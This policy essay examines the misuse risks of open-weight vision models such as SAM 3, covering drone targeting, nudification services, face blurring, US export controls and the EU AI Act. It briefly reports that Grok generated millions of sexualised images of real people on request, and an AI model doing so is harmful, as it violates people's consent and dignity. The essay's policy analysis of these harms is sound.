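Militaries also have data that outsiders can't easily match. Ukraine's defence ministry gives companies access to a platform with five million images of military equipment, according to Fakti.bg. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). Withholding the weights of a general detector would hardly set back an organisation with this much data.

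Small forces have more to gain. Azhnyuk, who sells these drones, told NPR that AI gives the weaker side an "asymmetric advantage" and can make it 10,000 times more effective, though that figure is clearly not a measurement. CSIS offers a more useful estimate: autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Much of this gain comes from keeping drones on course when jamming cuts their radio link. CSIS doesn't say how much an open detector contributes, so it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to published weights.

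An open detector spares a small company the work of developing its own, which may decide whether it can enter the business. That seems to matter in Ukraine, where more than 200 companies make AI drones, but those companies also have a government that buys their products and supplies data. An insurgent group would have no such support. It would need less military data to attack civilians, though, because ordinary detectors already recognise people and cars. That danger has existed since the first good open detectors were released, and it would have remained if Meta had kept SAM 3 closed.

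SAM 3 helps a small force mostly by speeding up labeling. Both sides in Ukraine use camouflage and decoys, so developers have to keep updating their models with new pictures. Automatic masks save more time for a team that relabels its data every few weeks than for one that labels it once. Someone still has to decide whether a vehicle is real and whose it is, because a mask only marks where the vehicle is in the image.

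Reka's hosted SAM 3.1 could provide most of this saving, at about $20 for 10,000 pictures, but few armies would want to send battlefield footage to an outside company.

Whether a small force's gain counts as harm depends on who is fighting and how. Russia uses AI drones in its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine uses them to defend itself. A developer can't publish weights for only one side, and even the American export control on some software for analysing geospatial images covers only a narrow kind of tool. If Meta had withheld SAM 3, large and small armies would still have had YOLO. A large army would have lost very little, and a small one would have spent more time labelling data.

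## Segmentation in the making of fake nude images

A nudification service takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude picture of them, usually without their consent. Some services select part of the photograph and use an image generator to replace it. A segmentation model can make the selection, but the harm comes from the generator, which creates the nude body. Researchers have counted the services and their visitors, but none of the main studies seems to name a segmentation model that any service uses. Open models such as SAM 3 probably add very little to this abuse, since people can make the selection in many other ways. Developers of open image and video generators contribute far more to the abuse and can do more to reduce it.

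### Selecting and replacing

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) explains that "undress" features replace a region of a photograph with generated content, as ordinary photo editors do when they remove a stranger from a holiday picture. Face-swap apps put the victim's face on a picture of someone else's nude body. General image models can also make such edits from a typed request, as Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, did for users in the winter of 2025–26.

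Only the "undress" features need an outline of the clothing. A face swap has to find the face, which ordinary face detectors have done for many years. A person who types a request to an image model doesn't select anything.

Even when a service uses a mask, the mask contains no information about the body under the clothes. An online shop could use the same mask to show a coat in another colour. The generator fills the marked area based on what it has learned from pictures of other people.

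### Four studies of the services

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, went through websites as a visitor would and recorded what the sites advertised. Their study appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2025. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarises research by Kaylee Williams of Columbia University on the apps' features, marketing and policies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) measured traffic, advertising and payments. Daffalla and colleagues tested face-swap apps with AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist.

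| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | 20 websites, July 2024 | 19 specialised in undressing women; half mentioned the consent of the person pictured |
| Williams, summarised by Bernard | 29 apps, from 101 candidates | All made explicit images of women and 12 also made them of men; 26 had a free trial or free tier |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 websites, March 2026 | Over 40 million visitors a month; of the 163 sites open to British users, 2 verified ages |
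| Daffalla and colleagues | 155 face-swap apps, from 420 found | 70% had no technical safeguard against nude images (80% on Apple's store, 59% on Google's) |

The visitor figure is a modelled estimate, and it may count the same person more than once if they visit several sites. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in one month to 34 services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concludes that the market has grown since then. This is likely, but part of the increase must come from the institute's longer list of sites. The average number of visitors per site fell from about 700,000 to about 220,000.

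Some of the apps Williams studied return a body with female sex characteristics when the user submits a photograph of a man. A segmentation model can outline a man's jacket just as well as a woman's, so this fault almost certainly comes from the generator, which seems to have been trained mainly on pictures of women.

The largest documented episode involved a closed service, so nobody had to download a model to take part. *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (444, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. That average of over 11,000 an hour is well above the peak of 6,700 an hour that Daffalla and colleagues cite from another estimate, though the two estimates may define such images differently. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January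 and added safeguards five days later, steps that a developer could not have imposed on a generator people had already downloaded. People were still posting thousands of requests in March, but by then Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them.

None of the four studies appears to identify a segmentation model, though the Institute for Strategic Dialogue names the general image generators that such tools typically depend on. Its researchers and Gibson and colleagues uploaded no pictures, for ethical reasons, and Daffalla and colleagues saw only the finished images, so these methods were unlikely to reveal which software selected parts of an image. Some services may well use SAM or SAM 2 without outsiders knowing, but there is no good public evidence that they do.

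### What the segmentation model adds

Applying the marginal-risk steps of Kapoor and colleagues to the segmentation model alone gives a clearer answer. The two kinds of abuser that matter here are a person, often a teenager, who has a photograph of somebody they know, and a business that processes pictures for thousands of customers.

Someone who wants to alter a single photograph gains almost nothing from an open segmentation model, because they can select the area by hand in an ordinary photo editor or use a service that requires no selection. Models that outline clothing also existed before SAM, because fashion researchers and online shops wanted them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces open-source tools for this kind of abuse back to 2017, six years before Meta released SAM.

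Automation could matter more to a business. If it received 100,000 photographs a day and a worker needed 30 seconds to outline the clothing in each, the work would take more than 830 hours a day. SAM 3, which can find objects from a typed phrase, would need about 50 minutes on one H200 chip. But Graphika had already described these services as automated, large-scale businesses in 2023, about two years before SAM 3 was released. The realistic alternative to SAM 3 is therefore an older clothing model, and SAM 3 would produce at most a somewhat better outline.

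An open segmentation model doesn't weaken the existing defences. Nudity filters, the removal of apps from app stores and criminal law all work the same way whether a person or a model selected the part of the image to alter.

The main uncertainty is whether better outlines make the fakes more convincing, which nobody seems to have measured. How convincing they are may matter less than it seems. Ding and Suresh point out that many of these images are noticeably fake, and some are even labelled as fake, yet they still damage the victim's health, reputation and relationships.

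Abusers without open segmentation models could still select the area to alter by hand, swap faces or type a request. Even a perfect mask would be useless to them without a generator that can produce nude bodies. The considerable marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for open models and sexual images therefore comes from the generators.

### The case against video generators

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger case against some developers of open-weight video generators. It compares how often ten popular model families appeared in searches of ordinary and sexual AI forums. Two families accounted for about 86% of the hits on the sexual forums but only 40% on the ordinary ones. This evidence is indirect because it counts sexual content in general rather than images of real people made without consent.

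They conclude that developers who publish a capable generator's weights without adequately filtering its training data or adding safeguards afterwards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. None of the ten developers reported testing what their model could do once fine-tuned for sexual content.

The best evidence that developers have a choice comes from two versions of an open image generator. The developer filtered adult images out of the second version's training data, and users complained that this version was poor at making sexual content. On a large model-sharing site, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models for sexual content derived from the first version and 186 from the second.

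That 199-fold difference overstates the effect of filtering, because the second version was much less popular for everything. The paper's ratios imply that it also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual derivatives. For every 100 non-sexual derivatives, the first version had 49 sexual ones and the second had 20. Filtering therefore seems to have cut this ratio by more than half, and perhaps did more if it also helped make the second version unpopular. Filtering doesn't always work, however. One of the video developers also reported filtering its data, though in little detail, and its models were still among the most popular for sexual content.

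Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get past them. They cite research on online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Their argument responds to an objection developers could raise, that abusers will switch to another generator, much as they could switch to another segmentation model. Many of the people who make fake nudes are minors, who may give up more easily than professionals.

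Leaving nude pictures out of a generator's training data makes it worse at producing nudity until someone retrains it. A similar restriction doesn't work for segmentation, because a model that never learned to outline clothes would be useless to a clothes shop but would hardly inconvenience an abuser, who has many substitutes.

### Who can reduce the harm

Before publishing weights, developers of image generators can filter their training data, test how their models behave after fine-tuning, and offer access through a hosted service. These steps matter most for limiting misuse by people who run a generator on their own computers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that restrictions on platforms and payments hardly affect this group.

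Hosting platforms can remove models built to depict real people. One large site banned them in May 2025, but users saved over 5,000 and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. A ban by one site is less effective when another is slow to enforce its own rules.

App stores have removed many apps that openly promise to undress people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in images. The apps had 705 million downloads combined, though many of those users surely wanted them for something else. By June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's searches for such apps returned nothing. But searching for suspicious words misses apps with innocent descriptions, and none of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues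 examined called itself a nudification app. The researchers want stores and lawmakers to require safety filters in all face-swap apps.

Lawmakers have begun to target the tools used to make fake nude images as well as the images themselves. Creating intimate images of adults without their consent has been a crime in Britain since February 2026, and a law passed in April also criminalises supplying nudification tools. An EU ban on AI systems that make such images has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

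The EU ban also affects general image generators. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that providers need "adequate technical safeguards" against such material. 444 quotes the law firm Taylor Wessing, which thinks the ban can cover an ordinary generator that lacks protection and foreseeably produces these images without much technical modification. The ban doesn't fully cover private users. The Czech regulator told Lidovky.cz's *Evropa zpřísňuje boj proti AI. Cílem je porno a falešný obsah* that someone acting purely privately doesn't count as deploying a system, though other laws may still apply. A segmentation model produces no pictures, so the ban as reported doesn't seem to cover one published on its own.

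The developer of a segmentation model has few useful options. It could forbid nudification in its licence, which would give it grounds to act against a business caught using the model for this. It could also refuse to supply known nudification services and avoid packaging the model with a generator that has no safeguards. Blocking words for clothing in a hosted demo would inconvenience shops and prevent almost no misuse.

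Meta would probably protect more people by rejecting advertisements for nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram than by making any change to SAM 3. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one such advertisement appeared over 600 times on the two platforms between April and July 2025, although Meta had promised to act against the promotion of these tools.

### Blurring faces and number plates

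The same masks can protect people. Software can hide a face by blurring only the pixels inside the face's mask, as Meta's demo site does for videos.

A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so three passers-by who stay in view need 5,400 outlines. Drawing them by hand at five seconds each takes seven and a half hours. A model can do most of this in minutes, but somebody still has to check the result. If the model missed one face in 1% of the frames, that face would be visible in 18 of them, and a single clear frame can be enough to recognise someone.

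Blurring faces can also keep a photograph from being used to make a fake nude. Most of the tools that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined need only a picture of the person, so a school that blurs its pupils' faces before publishing photographs gives abusers fewer usable pictures.

Older software already blurs faces and number plates well, so SAM 3 adds little here too. It is more useful for details that have no dedicated detector, such as a school crest, a name badge or a house number, because the user can type what to hide. With open weights, a school or a women's shelter can also keep the unblurred pictures on its own computer.

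## Government rules: export control, the NTIA report and the EU AI Act

In January 2020 the United States restricted exports of one kind of software that finds objects in satellite and aerial images. The restriction seems to have lapsed in 2023, and it would not have covered SAM 3 or DINOv3. American export rules also exempt most software that anyone can download. The 2024 NTIA report advised against restricting open weights, and officials have since concentrated on the largest language models and on Chinese developers. The EU AI Act gives developers of multimodal models some duties but probably does not cover pure segmentation models. Its bans on certain biometric uses matter more for vision models because they apply regardless of which model a system uses.

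### The 2020 control on geospatial software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls. Its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created a control on such software, ECCN 0D521. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials judged applications case by case. The only licence exception was for exports by or to US government agencies.

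The Bureau can place an item in this temporary category if the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. In its notice, the Bureau repeated that general test but did not say which reason applied here.

The control covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. This type of network recognises images by sliding small filters across them. To be covered, the software also had to do all four things in the table.

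| What the software had to do | SAM 3 | DINOv3's satellite weights |
|---|---|---|
| Give users a graphical interface for picking out objects in geospatial images and point clouds, to collect positive and negative samples | Meta's demo site has an interface, but for ordinary pictures and video | No |
| Even out differences in scale, colour and rotation between the positive samples | No | No |
| Train a deep convolutional network to detect the object from the samples | Meta's code fine-tunes SAM 3 itself, which is mainly a transformer, a different design | No; these models are transformers too |
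| Find objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the samples | No; it matches learned features with a phrase or an example | No; it returns embeddings |

Neither model comes close to meeting all four criteria. An engineer could use SAM 3 to label satellite pictures, then train a small convolutional detector on the labels. That detector would do most of what the Bureau seems to have worried about, but it would fall outside the control unless the tool also normalised the samples and matched rotational patterns. The criteria are so specific that they read almost like a description of one product, and a competitor could have avoided the control by leaving out a step.

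The classification lasted one year unless the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it. The United States had proposed an international version to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, but the group didn't formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) attributes both delays to the pandemic and extends the control a second time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a finding by the Under Secretary that it served national security or foreign policy, and a notice in the Federal Register.

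CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, shows no such notice in its amendment history. The entry remains, but the last amendment was in January 2022 and the expiry date is still January 2023. Unless the Bureau moved the software to another entry, it is now classed as EAR99, the category for items that the export regulations cover but the control list doesn't name. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or certain military users.

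### Why posting a model usually frees it from export control

Even a control with broader criteria would not have covered most open releases, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published software and information. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance on a public website. The exceptions are some encryption software and files for making guns on computer-controlled machines. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* cites the same provision to explain why most open-source software needs no export licence.

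A company may therefore need a licence to sell a target-finding program to one foreign customer, but it does not need one to give an equivalent program to the whole world. The exemption protects ordinary research and software development, and a licence requirement for public websites would be very hard to enforce, though the exemption seems backwards as a way of keeping a military advantage.

Muse Glimmer easily qualifies as publicly available under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if anyone can download it, because its Apache 2.0 licence permits redistribution. It is less clear whether SAM 3 and DINOv3 qualify, because Meta makes applicants fill in a form and rejects some of them, whereas the University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one with "no access controls". The SAM License allows redistribution, but only under the same terms,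 which exclude users under sanctions.

A lawyer could argue that these are restrictions on further dissemination. If so, the clause that Meta included to comply with trade controls may help bring the model under those controls. The ungated mirrors of SAM 3 support the opposite view, since the public can get the weights from them without asking anyone. The practical difference is probably small, because SAM 3 would most likely be classified as EAR99, and Meta's licence already excludes many of the users for whom EAR99 items need an export licence.

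### The NTIA report and its size limit

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of the Commerce Department, examined open weights under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It received 332 public comments and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), draws mainly on the comments and published research.

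NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open weights increase the risk compared with closed models.
- The models under review increase it compared with other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
- Future releases would increase it beyond what already published weights make possible.

The last condition compares each release with earlier ones, so small risks can still add up. NTIA recognized this and warned that publishing an unsafe model isn't wise just because another one already exists.

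NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical or biological weapons than sources on the internet did. It found that open models were already causing harm by making it cheap to create sexual abuse images of children and fake nudes of real people. The widely shared fakes of the singer Taylor Swift in early 2024, however, came from a closed generator. NTIA listed target recognition among the military uses that foreign governments might explore, but called the added risk to military research unknown.

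NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out in the future. It recommended collecting evidence, including through audits, and preparing to act if risks grew. One indicator it proposed was how long open models take to match closed ones.

NTIA's decision to wait was reasonable for large language models, because restrictions would have heavily burdened researchers and small companies while offering uncertain protection. But NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger may appear only after somebody has published the weights, which is the main problem with waiting.

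The NTIA report is much less useful for perception models because it leaves out nearly all of them. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights and serious potential dangers, and NTIA treated anything under 10 billion as out of scope. SAM 3 has 0.85 billion weights, and the largest DINOv3 has about seven billion. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion, is large enough but would also have to show dangerous abilities to be covered. NTIA admitted that size is a poor guide to ability, especially for models that handle images. No downloadable text-to-image model exceeded 10 billion weights at the time, so NTIA's evidence on fake nudes came from models below the limit.

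Under NTIA's second condition, a danger that a small detector already poses doesn't count as a marginal risk of a larger model. This is a sensible way to judge the larger model, but combined with the exclusion, it means that nobody assessed the danger from the small detector.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security created ECCN 4E091, an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control did not cover open weights, as Just Security noted. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the wider rule containing this control and would not enforce it. Trump had already revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models.

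In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. No government could force a similar shutdown of SAM 3, because its users don't depend on Meta's servers.

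By July officials were discussing measures against Chinese open-weight models, partly because they believed Chinese developers had trained them on the outputs of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", which Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats as a trade argument. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a list of organisations that American suppliers can't export to without a licence.

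A listing would limit what American companies could supply to a Chinese developer, such as chips, but it wouldn't by itself stop an American from downloading the developer's weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed no Chinese company over distillation by mid-October. The newsletter instead describes bans on government purchases and technical defences against copying.

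The Commerce Department then required suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. An analyst interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, citing the White House, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. The rule could slow the next model of that size, but it would hardly affect perception models, since those such as CLIP and PIGEON took far less computing power to train.

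American critics of restrictions disagree about how much to regulate open models. Just Security argued in August 2026 that closing American open-weight development would leave the world building on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but holds that developers of open models should be required to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. That seems right in principle, though it would require little of SAM 3's developer, which has few ways to reduce risk in the weights themselves.

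A licensing rule would also face a constitutional challenge. Some of NTIA's commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held it does for source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

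In October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds for large models of 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold. A segmentation model would be thousands of times too small, but the rules might cover it because of its ranking if officials counted a vision leaderboard as relevant. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

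### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act regulates both models and the systems built from them. Its duties for model developers apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria but does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, and a model that doesn't meet them can still count if it is general enough.

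SAM 3 fails the test however much computing its training took, because it returns masks. Finding and outlining objects is also only one kind of task, though someone could argue that a model able to find four million different things is general. DINOv3 is harder to classify. Its embeddings help other software segment objects, estimate depth and measure trees, which seems like a wide range of tasks, but each needs a further component. Both models are probably outside the category.

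For the Muse models, the usual estimate of training operations is six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens. Muse Glimmer reaches 10²³ at

10²³ / (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 560 billion tokens.

Developers usually train language models of this size on several trillion tokens, so Glimmer almost certainly counts. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active weights, would count with even fewer tokens.

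Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights, and describes the architecture and use.

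The Commission interprets "open-source" fairly strictly. A model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, sets thresholds based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The licence may require users to credit the developer, and the guidelines seem to allow narrow, proportionate safety restrictions on use.

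| | SAM 3 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model? | Probably not | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Licence | SAM License | Apache 2.0 | Custom, with a revenue threshold for sellers |
| Open-source exemption | Not needed | Probably | Probably not |
| Model duties that remain | None | Copyright policy and data summary | All four |

If SAM 3 counted as general-purpose, its licence would be a difficult case. Meta could defend the ban on weapons uses as a safety measure, but probably not the exclusion of the whole nuclear industry or the ban on reverse engineering. Muse Spark Open is a clearer case, because large companies need a separate agreement before they can sell access to it.

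The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Muse Spark Open would reach that threshold if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens, a high but plausible figure for a model of its kind. If it did, Meta would also have to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Glimmer would reach the threshold at about 56 trillion tokens, which is less likely.

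A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the code recognises that open weights are hard to monitor after release, and emphasises safeguards, documentation and user warnings before release. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

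### Biometric uses that the EU bans

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned several uses of AI systems, and these bans apply whoever built the model and whatever its licence. Four of them concern faces or bodies:

- building or enlarging a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or camera footage;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
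- sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition or similar identification by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people, stopping a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.

The ban on collecting faces indiscriminately is well chosen because a gallery of named faces is much harder to get than a face encoder. The ban on sorting people also covers the racial classification that CLIP's embeddings make easy. OpenAI could only advise against such uses in its model card, but a company that breaks an EU ban risks the same fines as a maker of nudification systems.

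Much of what open perception models add to surveillance doesn't involve biometric data, however. An operator who uses SAM 3 to search street cameras for "person carrying a placard" is looking for an object, so the biometric bans probably don't apply, even though the search reveals something about people's politics. The bans probably don't cover following a red coat from camera to camera either. Data protection law still limits both uses. The Act also classes some biometric systems that it doesn't ban as high-risk, and places duties on their makers and users.

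The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as target recognition in an army's drones. Its duties for users, like the nudification ban, don't apply to someone acting privately, such as a man who runs a face encoder at home to look for a former partner.

### Tiered release

In a report dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels proposed that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Özcan and colleagues expect that most current models could stay fully open. Under their proposal, if a model is above a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank screen applicants. Other users could work with the model in a closed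 environment without getting the files. If no form of open release is safe, the developer shouldn't publish the weights.

Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because one company can now publish a model similar to one that another considers too dangerous to release.

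The proposal suits a model like Muse Spark Open because the danger comes from information the model contains, which evaluators can test for. They could remove the model's refusals, measure how much it helps with a biological weapon, and choose a tier based on the result.

Evaluators would find it harder to decide what to test in SAM 3, which outlines a tumour, a bus or a demonstrator in the same way. If they judged it by its worst possible use, they would put it in a restricted tier along with every ordinary detector that recognises people. If they judged it by what it adds to those detectors, it would nearly always be fully open. Neither result would do much to limit surveillance. This isn't really a fault in the plan, because Özcan and colleagues limit it to advanced general-purpose models and warn against a single approach for all open weights. But policymakers can't simply extend it to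 perception models.

Tiered access could work for perception models with one dominant use. The danger of a photo locator like PIGEON is measurable as the share of ordinary photographs it can place within, say, 500 metres. Its developers could have given the weights only to vetted journalists and rescue organisations. Because another group published GeoCLIP within months, the benefit would have been brief unless that group had followed the same rules. A large gallery of named faces is a better candidate for tiered access, because it is hard to replace and very few people have a good reason to hold one.

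Checking applicants also achieves little if they can pass the files on, as the mirrors of SAM 3 show. A real restricted tier would have to forbid redistribution and check how recipients store the files. For SAM 3, those requirements would be less of a burden for a military contractor, who could use SAM 2.1 instead, than for a botanist who wants to measure leaves.
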